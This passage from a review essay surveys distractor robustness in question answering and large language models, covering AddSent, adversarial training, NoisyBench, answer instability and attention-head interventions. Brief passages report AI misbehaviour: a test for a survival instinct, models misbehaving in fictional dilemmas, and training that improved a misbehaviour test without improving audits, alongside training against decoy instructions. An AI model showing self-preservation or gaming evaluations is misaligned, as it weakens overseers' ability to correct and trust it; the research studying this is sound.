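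Suppose a model gives the fake answer a probability of 0.6, the correct answer 0.3 and everything else 0.1. If the exponent is −1 for the fake answer, 1 for the correct one and 0 for the rest, the adjusted probabilities are about 0.19, 0.72 and 0.09, so the model would now answer correctly.

Most of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested were trained on AddSent distractors. But in one experiment, the only altered training examples were ones with some words replaced by synonyms. The constraints raised F1 on distractor items from 48.8 to 77.2 for BERT and from 35.5 to 55.9 for Mnemonic Reader. The researchers don't report these models' scores on ordinary questions.

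These are very large gains, but the rules are well suited to AddSent. They generally treat two different entities of the same type as a conflict unless a database links them, and AddSent often creates distractors by replacing one name with another. The method also depends heavily on the software that finds entities and their relations. Of 100 errors that Zhou and colleagues examined, 71 came from failures in this software, such as not recognising "15 June 1520" as a single date.

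### Building WordNet into the model

Wang and Jiang (2018), in *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, used WordNet inside the model instead of correcting its output. (Chao Wang and Hui Jiang are not the Wang and Jiang who presented Match-LSTM.) Their model, the Knowledge Aided Reader (KAR), treats two words as connected if a chain of at most three WordNet relations links them. For example, a chain links "keratin" to "parrot" through "feather" and "bird".

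KAR uses these connections to guide its attention. When it relates words within a paragraph, each word receives information only from the words connected to it, about two on average, instead of from the whole paragraph. KAR scored 83.5 on the SQuAD test set, 60.1 on AddSent and 72.3 on AddOneSent.

Replacing this attention with ordinary attention lowered F1 by 4.2 points on the development questions, 7.8 on AddSent and 9.1 on AddOneSent. However, the trend that Miller and colleagues found predicts that a gain of 4.2 points on ordinary questions will come with a gain of about 6 on either adversarial test. That leaves only 1.5 to 3 points of additional robustness. KAR also uses WordNet only to find which words are connected, not how, so these connections don't distinguish words with similar meanings from words with opposite ones.

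### Shifting the word vectors during training

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, adapted the kind of adversarial training used for images. They changed the vectors that represent the words and left the text alone. Let $x$ be the word vectors of a training example, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss. The gradient $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$ gives the direction in which a small change to the vectors increases the loss fastest. The method takes a short step in that direction,

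$$r = \epsilon \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

and trains the model on both versions with the same answer, by minimising $L(x,y) + L(x+r,y)$. For SQuAD, the size of the step, $\epsilon$, was 1% of the length of $x$.

The researchers' best BERT-large model, which also used a variant of this method on unlabelled questions, scored 92.4 on SQuAD (up from 91.4), 63.5 on AddSent (up from 61.0) and 72.5 on AddOneSent (up from 71.1). The method removed about 12% of the error on SQuAD, but only 6% on AddSent and 5% on AddOneSent. Yang and colleagues concluded that the adversarial gains came largely from better performance on ordinary questions.

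We should expect little more, because teaching a model to keep its answer when the input changes slightly addresses oversensitivity, while AddSent exploits overstability.

Reducing a model's errors on synonyms can increase its errors on antonyms. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while randomly replacing words with synonyms. They then attacked it with synonyms and antonyms chosen to cause errors. The training reduced the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%, but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%. In one example, replacing "employers" with "employee" left BERT 99.5% confident that the sentence still followed.

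Distance between word vectors is a poor measure of difference in meaning. An antonym can be closer to the original word than a synonym is, so a model that learns to ignore all changes up to a certain distance will ignore some that alter meaning.

This trade-off can be avoided. Chen and colleagues also trained models to give a sentence a similar vector when its words were replaced with synonyms, and a different vector when they were replaced with antonyms. For BERT, this cut the success rate of antonym attacks to 34% and of synonym attacks to 26%. But it required training on antonym replacements, one of the changes AddSent makes.

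*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) found a similar division across several methods. Altering the text gave better robustness, while altering the vectors mainly improved performance on ordinary data. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reported improvements in both robustness and ordinary performance from shifting word vectors during pretraining. With this pretraining, BERT-base scored 90.8 on SQuAD, compared with 89.6 after ordinary pretraining of about the same duration.

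A later experiment also suggests that the 2019 conclusion was too pessimistic. In *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-base with shifted vectors and averaged the results of four runs. F1 rose by 0.6 points on ordinary questions (from 91.5 to 92.1), 3.5 on AddSent (from 59.7 to 63.2) and 3.8 on AddOneSent (from 68.8 to 72.6). Given the general trend, one would expect gains of about one point each on AddSent and AddOneSent.

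They did slightly better with a version that applies the same shift to every occurrence of a word in the paragraph, and a separate shift to its occurrences in the question. This model scored 64.7 on AddSent and 73.6 on AddOneSent. Perhaps both versions make word matching less reliable during training, because a word's vector in the question no longer quite matches its vector in the paragraph. The researchers did not test this explanation.

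Yeh and Chen's method, QAInfomax, changes the training objective in another way. It rewards a model when the vectors for the answer's words carry information about the surrounding text and about the question and paragraph as a whole. This is meant to stop the model from choosing an answer based on a few matching words. QAInfomax raised BERT-base from 51.0 to 54.5 on AddSent and from 63.4 to 64.9 on AddOneSent. It left the ordinary score almost unchanged and made training 28% slower.

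### Training on unanswerable questions

Training on SQuAD 2.0 is another way to teach models about small differences in meaning, because many of its unanswerable questions resemble answerable ones. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training helps models resist distractors. They trained three models separately on each version of SQuAD, then tested them on answerable questions whose passages contained distractors similar to AddOneSent's.

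| Model | F1 with distractor, trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, may decline | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

At first, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 seemed to do worse, because the distractor often made them decline questions they had answered correctly without it. RoBERTa did this on 20.5% of all questions. It changed from a right answer to a wrong one on another 8.0%, compared with 24.5% for the RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD 1.1.

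When Tran and colleagues made the models answer every question, those trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 5 to 7 points higher with distractors than those trained on SQuAD 1.1. Without distractors, the two groups scored almost the same. The improvement also appeared on four of five other datasets, but not on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

Forcing a model to answer is reasonable only if every question has an answer. Otherwise, a user has to weigh fewer wrong answers against more refusals. Even without distractors, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 failed to answer 14.5% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 8.0% for the other version.

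The models also still relied on word matching. Tran and colleagues made a new distractor by repeating most of the question and adding "not" before an adjective, as in "base64 choice is typically left not independent". When the models could decline to answer, their F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, mostly because they declined questions they had answered before. The researchers suspect that the models find the sentence that best matches the question and use only that sentence to decide whether the question has an answer. They did not run this test on models trained on SQuAD 1.1, so it can't show whether training on unanswerable questions caused the weakness.

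### Gains and costs

The table gives the change in F1 from each method. The rows for sub-part alignment and linguistic constraints cover only altered items. The last row uses Tran and colleagues' own distractors.

| Method | Model | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-part alignment | BERT-base | −3.1 | +7.9 | +7.5 | Lower ordinary score |
| Linguistic constraints | BERT-base | – | +28.4 | – | Needs reliable entity matching |
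| WordNet attention | KAR | +4.2 | +7.8 | +9.1 | Needs a specially built model |
| Shifted vectors (2019) | BERT-large | +1.0 | +2.5 | +1.4 | More computation in training |
| Shifted vectors, shared by word (2021) | RoBERTa-base | +0.8 | +5.0 | +4.8 | More computation in training |
| QAInfomax | BERT-base | +0.1 | +3.5 | +1.5 | 28% slower training |
| Unanswerable questions | RoBERTa | −0.1 | – | +4.6 | Model must not decline |

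For comparison, training on AddSentDiverse raised BERT-base by about 30 points on AddSent with almost no loss on ordinary questions. Only the linguistic constraints come close to that gain. The other methods gain less than ten points, but some of the gains extend beyond AddSent. Chen and Durrett tested their system on universal triggers, short strings that push a model toward a chosen answer in any paragraph. On "why" questions, the triggers lowered their system's score by 3.8 points and BERT's by 16.8. Their system also scored 38.4 on questions from school textbooks, compared with 25.3 for BERT.

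The linguistic constraints may not carry over as well to distractors that keep the names and change the verb. Zhou and colleagues found that, after training that included distractors, Mnemonic Reader scored 66.3 on distractor items with only the verb constraint and 69.0 with no constraints.

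## Distractor tests and distractor training for large language models

Large language models write their own answers instead of selecting a span, and they may have to read thousands of words first, so their distractor tests differ from AddSent. The distractor may be an unneeded fact in an arithmetic problem, a retrieved document, or an earlier conversation on another topic. It often contains no fake answer, so researchers measure any loss of accuracy, whether or not the model copied its error from the distractor.

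Written answers are also harder to score. F1 penalises a correct answer for being a full sentence, so many studies ask a second language model to judge it. The format of the question also affects scores. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked models about long computer programs. With 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of Python code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.5% when it chose from four options and 42.5% when it wrote the answer. If it had known 42.5% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 57% with options, so the options must have helped in some other way, unless the judge was too strict.

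Shi and colleagues were the first to test large language models with distractors, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). They added one irrelevant sentence to grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and accuracy fell substantially. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), it helped to include solved problems with irrelevant facts in the prompt, or to use self-consistency, which means sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. Self-consistency is only a partial remedy, since in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* it improved Llama 2 models' robustness to whole paragraphs of distracting text by just 4.2 F1 points.

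### Unneeded facts in arithmetic problems

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a test that controls the number of distractors exactly. They start from a graph of quantities, with arrows showing which quantities determine others. One path through the graph leads to the answer. They then add quantities that the solution doesn't need, turn the whole graph into sentences and shuffle them. One problem asks how many Meat Markets a campus has. A distractor defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as a sum that includes the number of Meat Markets, so it mentions Meat Markets but doesn't help to count them.

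The main score, step accuracy, counts a solution as correct only if every equation in it is right and uses quantities that the model has already defined. On five-step problems, raising the number of distractors from one to fifteen lowered the step accuracy of Grok-3-Beta from 43% to 19% and that of GPT-4.1 from 26% to 2%. Each figure is based on 100 problems, so the margin of error is up to 10 points, but both drops are larger.

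The models' final answers suffered less. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the solution format, which the models learned from five examples in the prompt. Lucky guesses may also have contributed. The problems use arithmetic modulo 5, in which only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so each has just five possible answers.

The researchers also report that the error rate $E$ grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors $m$:

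$$E(m) \propto m^{\delta}$$

For Grok-3-Beta, they give an exponent $\delta$ of 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The second figure doesn't fit the scores. An error rate that rises from 57% to 81% while $m$ grows fifteenfold implies

$$\delta = \frac{\ln(81/57)}{\ln 15} \approx 0.13$$

An exponent of 0.49 would put the error rate far above 100%. The scores show that additional distractors keep raising the error rate, but they are weak evidence that it rises much faster on longer problems.

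### Documents, conversations and hard negatives

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models on a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven datasets of four kinds: questions about retrieved documents, reasoning problems, tests of a model's values and biases, and tasks that require tools. The models received each of 2,766 questions alone and with three kinds of distractor:

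- Random documents, drawn from a set of passages for another question-answering task.
- Random chats, drawn from a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
- Hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the question but don't help to answer it.

Hard negatives are the most similar to AddSent's distractors. Some came with the document datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote others. A language model checked that each new distractor did not change the correct answer or reveal it. AddSent uses people for this check.

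| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

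Hard negatives lowered every model's average the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without distractors, but gpt-oss-120b did better with hard negatives.

These averages exaggerate the drops because they are harmonic means, which give very low scores a lot of weight. Lee and colleagues report that performance fell by up to 80%, the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Much of that drop comes from a single tool-use test, on which the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its eleven scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, or by 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary average fell by 29% instead of the reported 38%.

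The effect also varied greatly between tasks and models. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. On the same multi-document questions, gpt-oss-120b fell from 77.0 to 72.4. A single average is therefore a poor predictor of how a given model will do on a given task.

Lee and colleagues conclude that random text is enough to make models misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. Their evidence includes Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias, but the lower score is from the test with hard negatives. The model scored 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chats. A test for signs of a survival instinct supports the conclusion better, since random chats lowered the model's score from 84.4 to 53.7, though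 the model may only have failed to follow the question.

Giving models tools such as document search and a calculator raised their scores on inputs without distractors but lowered them when distractors were present. A model that searches again because of a misleading document can add even more irrelevant text to its input.

### Changes that the average hides

Irrelevant text can also change a model's answers without changing its average score. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words before questions from four datasets. Eight models each answered every question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it.

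For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the share of correct answers with the added text minus the share without it. The average of $\Delta_i$ over $N$ questions is the change in accuracy that a benchmark would normally report. The researchers also calculate what they call instability:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Instability is the average size of the changes in accuracy on individual questions, whether accuracy rises or falls. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 30% to 70% on another, the average change is zero, but the instability is 40 points. Instability serves the same purpose as a count of changed answers.

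Some instability is due to chance. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even when nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimate this effect by repeatedly drawing both sets from the answers given without added text, then subtract it. The table shows their corrected results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions where the model's accuracy fell most.

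| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Drop on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
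| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. Its accuracy fell by almost 20 points on the worst tenth of the questions, but gains on other questions left its average unchanged. Some averages did change. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts.

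The questions that changed differed from model to model, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. With AddSent, by contrast, a distractor chosen to mislead one system usually misled others too. AddSent exploits a weakness that systems share, whereas pseudo-words contain nothing that could be mistaken for an answer. The pseudo-word result is closer to the oversensitivity of image classifiers. Doing well on AddSent is therefore little evidence that a model would do well on the pseudo-word test, and vice versa.

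More natural text (random web pages, or earlier questions and answers) also produced instability in GPT-5.4, and the questions it affected partly overlapped with those that pseudo-words affected. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect.

Reasoning before answering helped, though most of the models in the table answered without it. GPT-5.4's instability fell sharply with a small amount of reasoning, and GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 when it was asked to work step by step. Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst drops further.

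Lee and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their data, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question. They infer that extra reasoning often does harm, but a hard distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the error. Zhang and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning directly, which is better evidence of its effect, although their pseudo-words gave the models nothing misleading to reason about.

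### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

It is harder to explain why an unrelated sentence would harm a model than why a distractor with a fake answer would. An earlier study, *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), found that language models give extra probability to words that have already appeared in the input, even irrelevant ones. Those words then compete more strongly with the right answer, but this doesn't explain why support for the right answer itself should fall.

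In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for that missing part in five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. One of their examples is "The capital of Germany is", which the model should complete with "Berlin". The table shows how much an added sentence changed the score for "Berlin" before softmax converts scores into probabilities.

| Added sentence | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
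|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If all other scores stayed the same, a change of −1.1 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third. The sentence about France most resembles an AddSent distractor, since it gives the same fact about a different country, yet it raised the score for "Berlin". This model had no paragraph to read and answered from memory, so the sentence probably helped by showing the kind of answer expected. Whether such a sentence helps or harms can depend on the task.

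The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier words to the position where it predicts the next one. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier words, so whatever it gives to an irrelevant sentence it takes from the rest of the input. The researchers scored each head $h$ by

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \, \max(0,\; d_i^{\text{clean}} - d_i^{\text{irr}})$$

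Here $a_i$ is the head's attention to the irrelevant text in example $i$, and $d_i$ is how much the head's output directly supports the right answer, measured without that text (clean) and with it (irr). A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and supports the right answer less when that text is present. Kukreja and colleagues call the highest-scoring ones intrusion heads.

They then split each head's output into the part that comes from the irrelevant text and the part that comes from everything else. The first part promoted words related to the distractor but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The right answer lost support mostly because the second part became weaker. In the example, "Berlin" loses support mainly because the heads pass on less of what the question contributes, not because "Computers" directly suppresses it.

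This suggests that stopping a few heads from attending to the added text could help. If a head gives a share $a$ of its attention to that text, blocking that attention multiplies the contributions of the rest of the text by $1/(1-a)$, an increase of 25% when $a = 0.2$. Blocking about ten heads in this way, or 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the accuracy that four of the models had lost to distractors, averaged over two sets of arithmetic problems and two sets of questions about documents. Blocking the top twenty recovered only 31%, probably because some of those heads also carry useful information.

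The researchers chose the heads using simple facts and unrelated text, then used the same heads for all four tasks. Some of those tasks had distractors on the same subject as the question, so the remedy also worked on kinds of distractor that weren't used to design it. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and someone has to specify which part of the input the heads should ignore.

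### Training on distractors and testing on others

After AddSentMod, the obvious way to check any distractor training is to test the model on distractors of a different kind or in a different position. Recent studies do this only in part.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on 30,000 of their arithmetic problems. The problems had no distractors, few (light), more (medium), many (hard), or a mixture of these levels. The training problems took up to 15 steps to solve, and the researchers also tested the model on problems that took 16 to 22.

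| Training problems | Distractors, up to 15 steps | Distractors, over 15 steps | No distractors, up to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 |
| Light | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 |
| Mixture | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

On problems of up to 15 steps, training on hard distractors more than doubled step accuracy when the problems contained distractors and did not lower it when they contained none. On long problems, models trained on light or medium distractors did worse than models trained without distractors, and the researchers don't explain why.

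The longer problems, which the study describes as out of distribution, differ only in length, since their distractors come from the same procedure and sentence patterns. The distractors' position is less of a concern than it was for AddSent because the sentences are in random order. A model could still have learned something specific to these patterns, which only a test with differently written distractors would reveal.

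Yang and colleagues also conclude that difficulty matters more than variety, since the mixture did worse than hard distractors alone. This doesn't conflict with Wang and Bansal's result, because Yang and colleagues varied only the number of distractors per problem, while Wang and Bansal varied the distractors' position and the fake answers.

Lee and colleagues compared two ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce a given answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a reward. The basic version rewarded a correct final answer. A second version, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), also rewarded quoting or paraphrasing the useful information in the input. The table gives harmonic means over the eleven datasets.

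| Model | Distractor | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Chats | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Chats | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
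| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Chats | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

(The 44.7 in the first row is the harmonic mean of the eleven scores that the study lists. The study itself gives 55.5, which those scores can't produce.)

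Supervised fine-tuning lowered eight of the nine averages. Reinforcement learning raised eight with the basic reward and all nine with RARE, but the largest model gained at most three points. The two Qwen models also started from different scores than in the main benchmark. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 18.7 on competition mathematics with random documents, compared with 60.0 in the main benchmark. Reinforcement learning with RARE raised its score only to 28.8, so these gains may not carry over to the stronger setup.

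The researchers blame the failure of supervised fine-tuning on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had. If so, the models should also have become worse at questions without distractors, but the comparison only includes questions with distractors. The problem may have been the answers the models had to imitate more than the distractors.

*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* gives some support for this. The researchers fine-tuned models on general questions, each with five retrieved documents, and tested them on other subjects. When trained on short reference answers, Llama-3-8B improved from 0.75 to 0.82 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on web-search questions, but fell from 0.61 to 0.49 on questions that need long answers. Training on answers that another language model had written from the same documents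 improved performance on every group of subjects outside the general questions. Longer answers are closer to what the model would have written without fine-tuning, so training on them changes it less.

Lee and colleagues trained their models with random documents, random chats and hard negatives, the same three kinds of distractor as in the test. They took the training texts from other sources and checked for overlap, so the models can't have memorised the test distractors. But the models may still have learned to recognise these three kinds of distractor. Lee and colleagues could test for this with their existing data by leaving hard negatives out of the training and keeping them in the test.

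In 2020, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained BERT on some kinds of distractor and tested it on others. On the held-out kinds that didn't follow the form of the question, the training recovered less than a quarter of the lost performance. Evidence for a general ability to ignore distractors is therefore still limited, and the strongest comes from blocking attention heads, which involves no training.

Developers now design training data to remove surface cues. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes inputs with one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data. A separate block names the instruction to carry out, and the correct output stays the same regardless of the number of decoys. A model that relies on an instruction's position or commanding tone will often carry out the wrong one and incur a higher loss. The reasoning is the same as for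 AddSentDiverse, but applied to instructions instead of facts.

Alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, has produced a result similar to the one on AddSentMod. In both cases, the score on the familiar test gave a misleading picture of what the training had achieved. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. The models improved on that test but not on separate audits. Other training that was less like the test carried over better. For example, after a model was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. The comparison with AddSent is only an analogy, because moving the distractor revealed which cue BiDAF had learned, while a gap between a test and an audit doesn't identify what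 a model has learned instead of good behaviour.

### AddSent and current models

Most of the models in these studies are well behind those in use in December 2026, when the strongest public models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on NoisyBench, dates from 2025, and the models in the attention-head study are small and date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-5.5 is the closest to the current generation and was the most stable of the models that answered without reasoning. People now mostly use models that reason, so today's models are probably less affected by distractors than these results suggest. The size of the difference is unknown, because the model that scored best without distractors was not always the most robust to them.

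*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models score substantially lower on AddSent than on ordinary SQuAD questions. Nobody seems to have published AddSent scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

A new score would also be hard to interpret, because the AddSent items have been public since 2017 and may be in the models' training data. A model could have been trained on the questions with their correct answers, or learned that "Jeff Dean" is a fake answer.

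A model may have learned the facts from its training data even if that data did not include the test items. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched a public collection of 97 million web pages used to train the small nanochat models. For 70.9% of the questions in the SQuAD development set, the source of AddSent's questions, they found a page that gives the answer. A model that has memorized the answer can give it despite a distractor, without detecting that the distractor is about the wrong person.

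The effect of such knowledge was modest in these small models. Given the original SQuAD paragraph, one of the largest correctly answered 77.9% of the questions whose answers were in its training data and 73.7% of the others. Part of this gap may exist because questions about well-known facts are easier. Larger models remember more, so the effect could be greater for them.

Distractors lowered nanochat's scores even on questions whose answers were in its training data. On such questions, asked by Google users, a mid-sized version scored 49.2% with only the relevant passage, 44.7% with one irrelevant passage added between that passage and the question, and 37.8% with four added. The model did best when the relevant passage came right before the question and worst when it was between two distractors, so Gu and colleagues would have measured a different effect if they had tested only one position.

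New items would be more informative than the public file for testing a current model. AddSent's procedure works on any paragraph with questions, so researchers could apply it to articles written after the model's training data ends, using new fake answers and placing the distractor in several positions.
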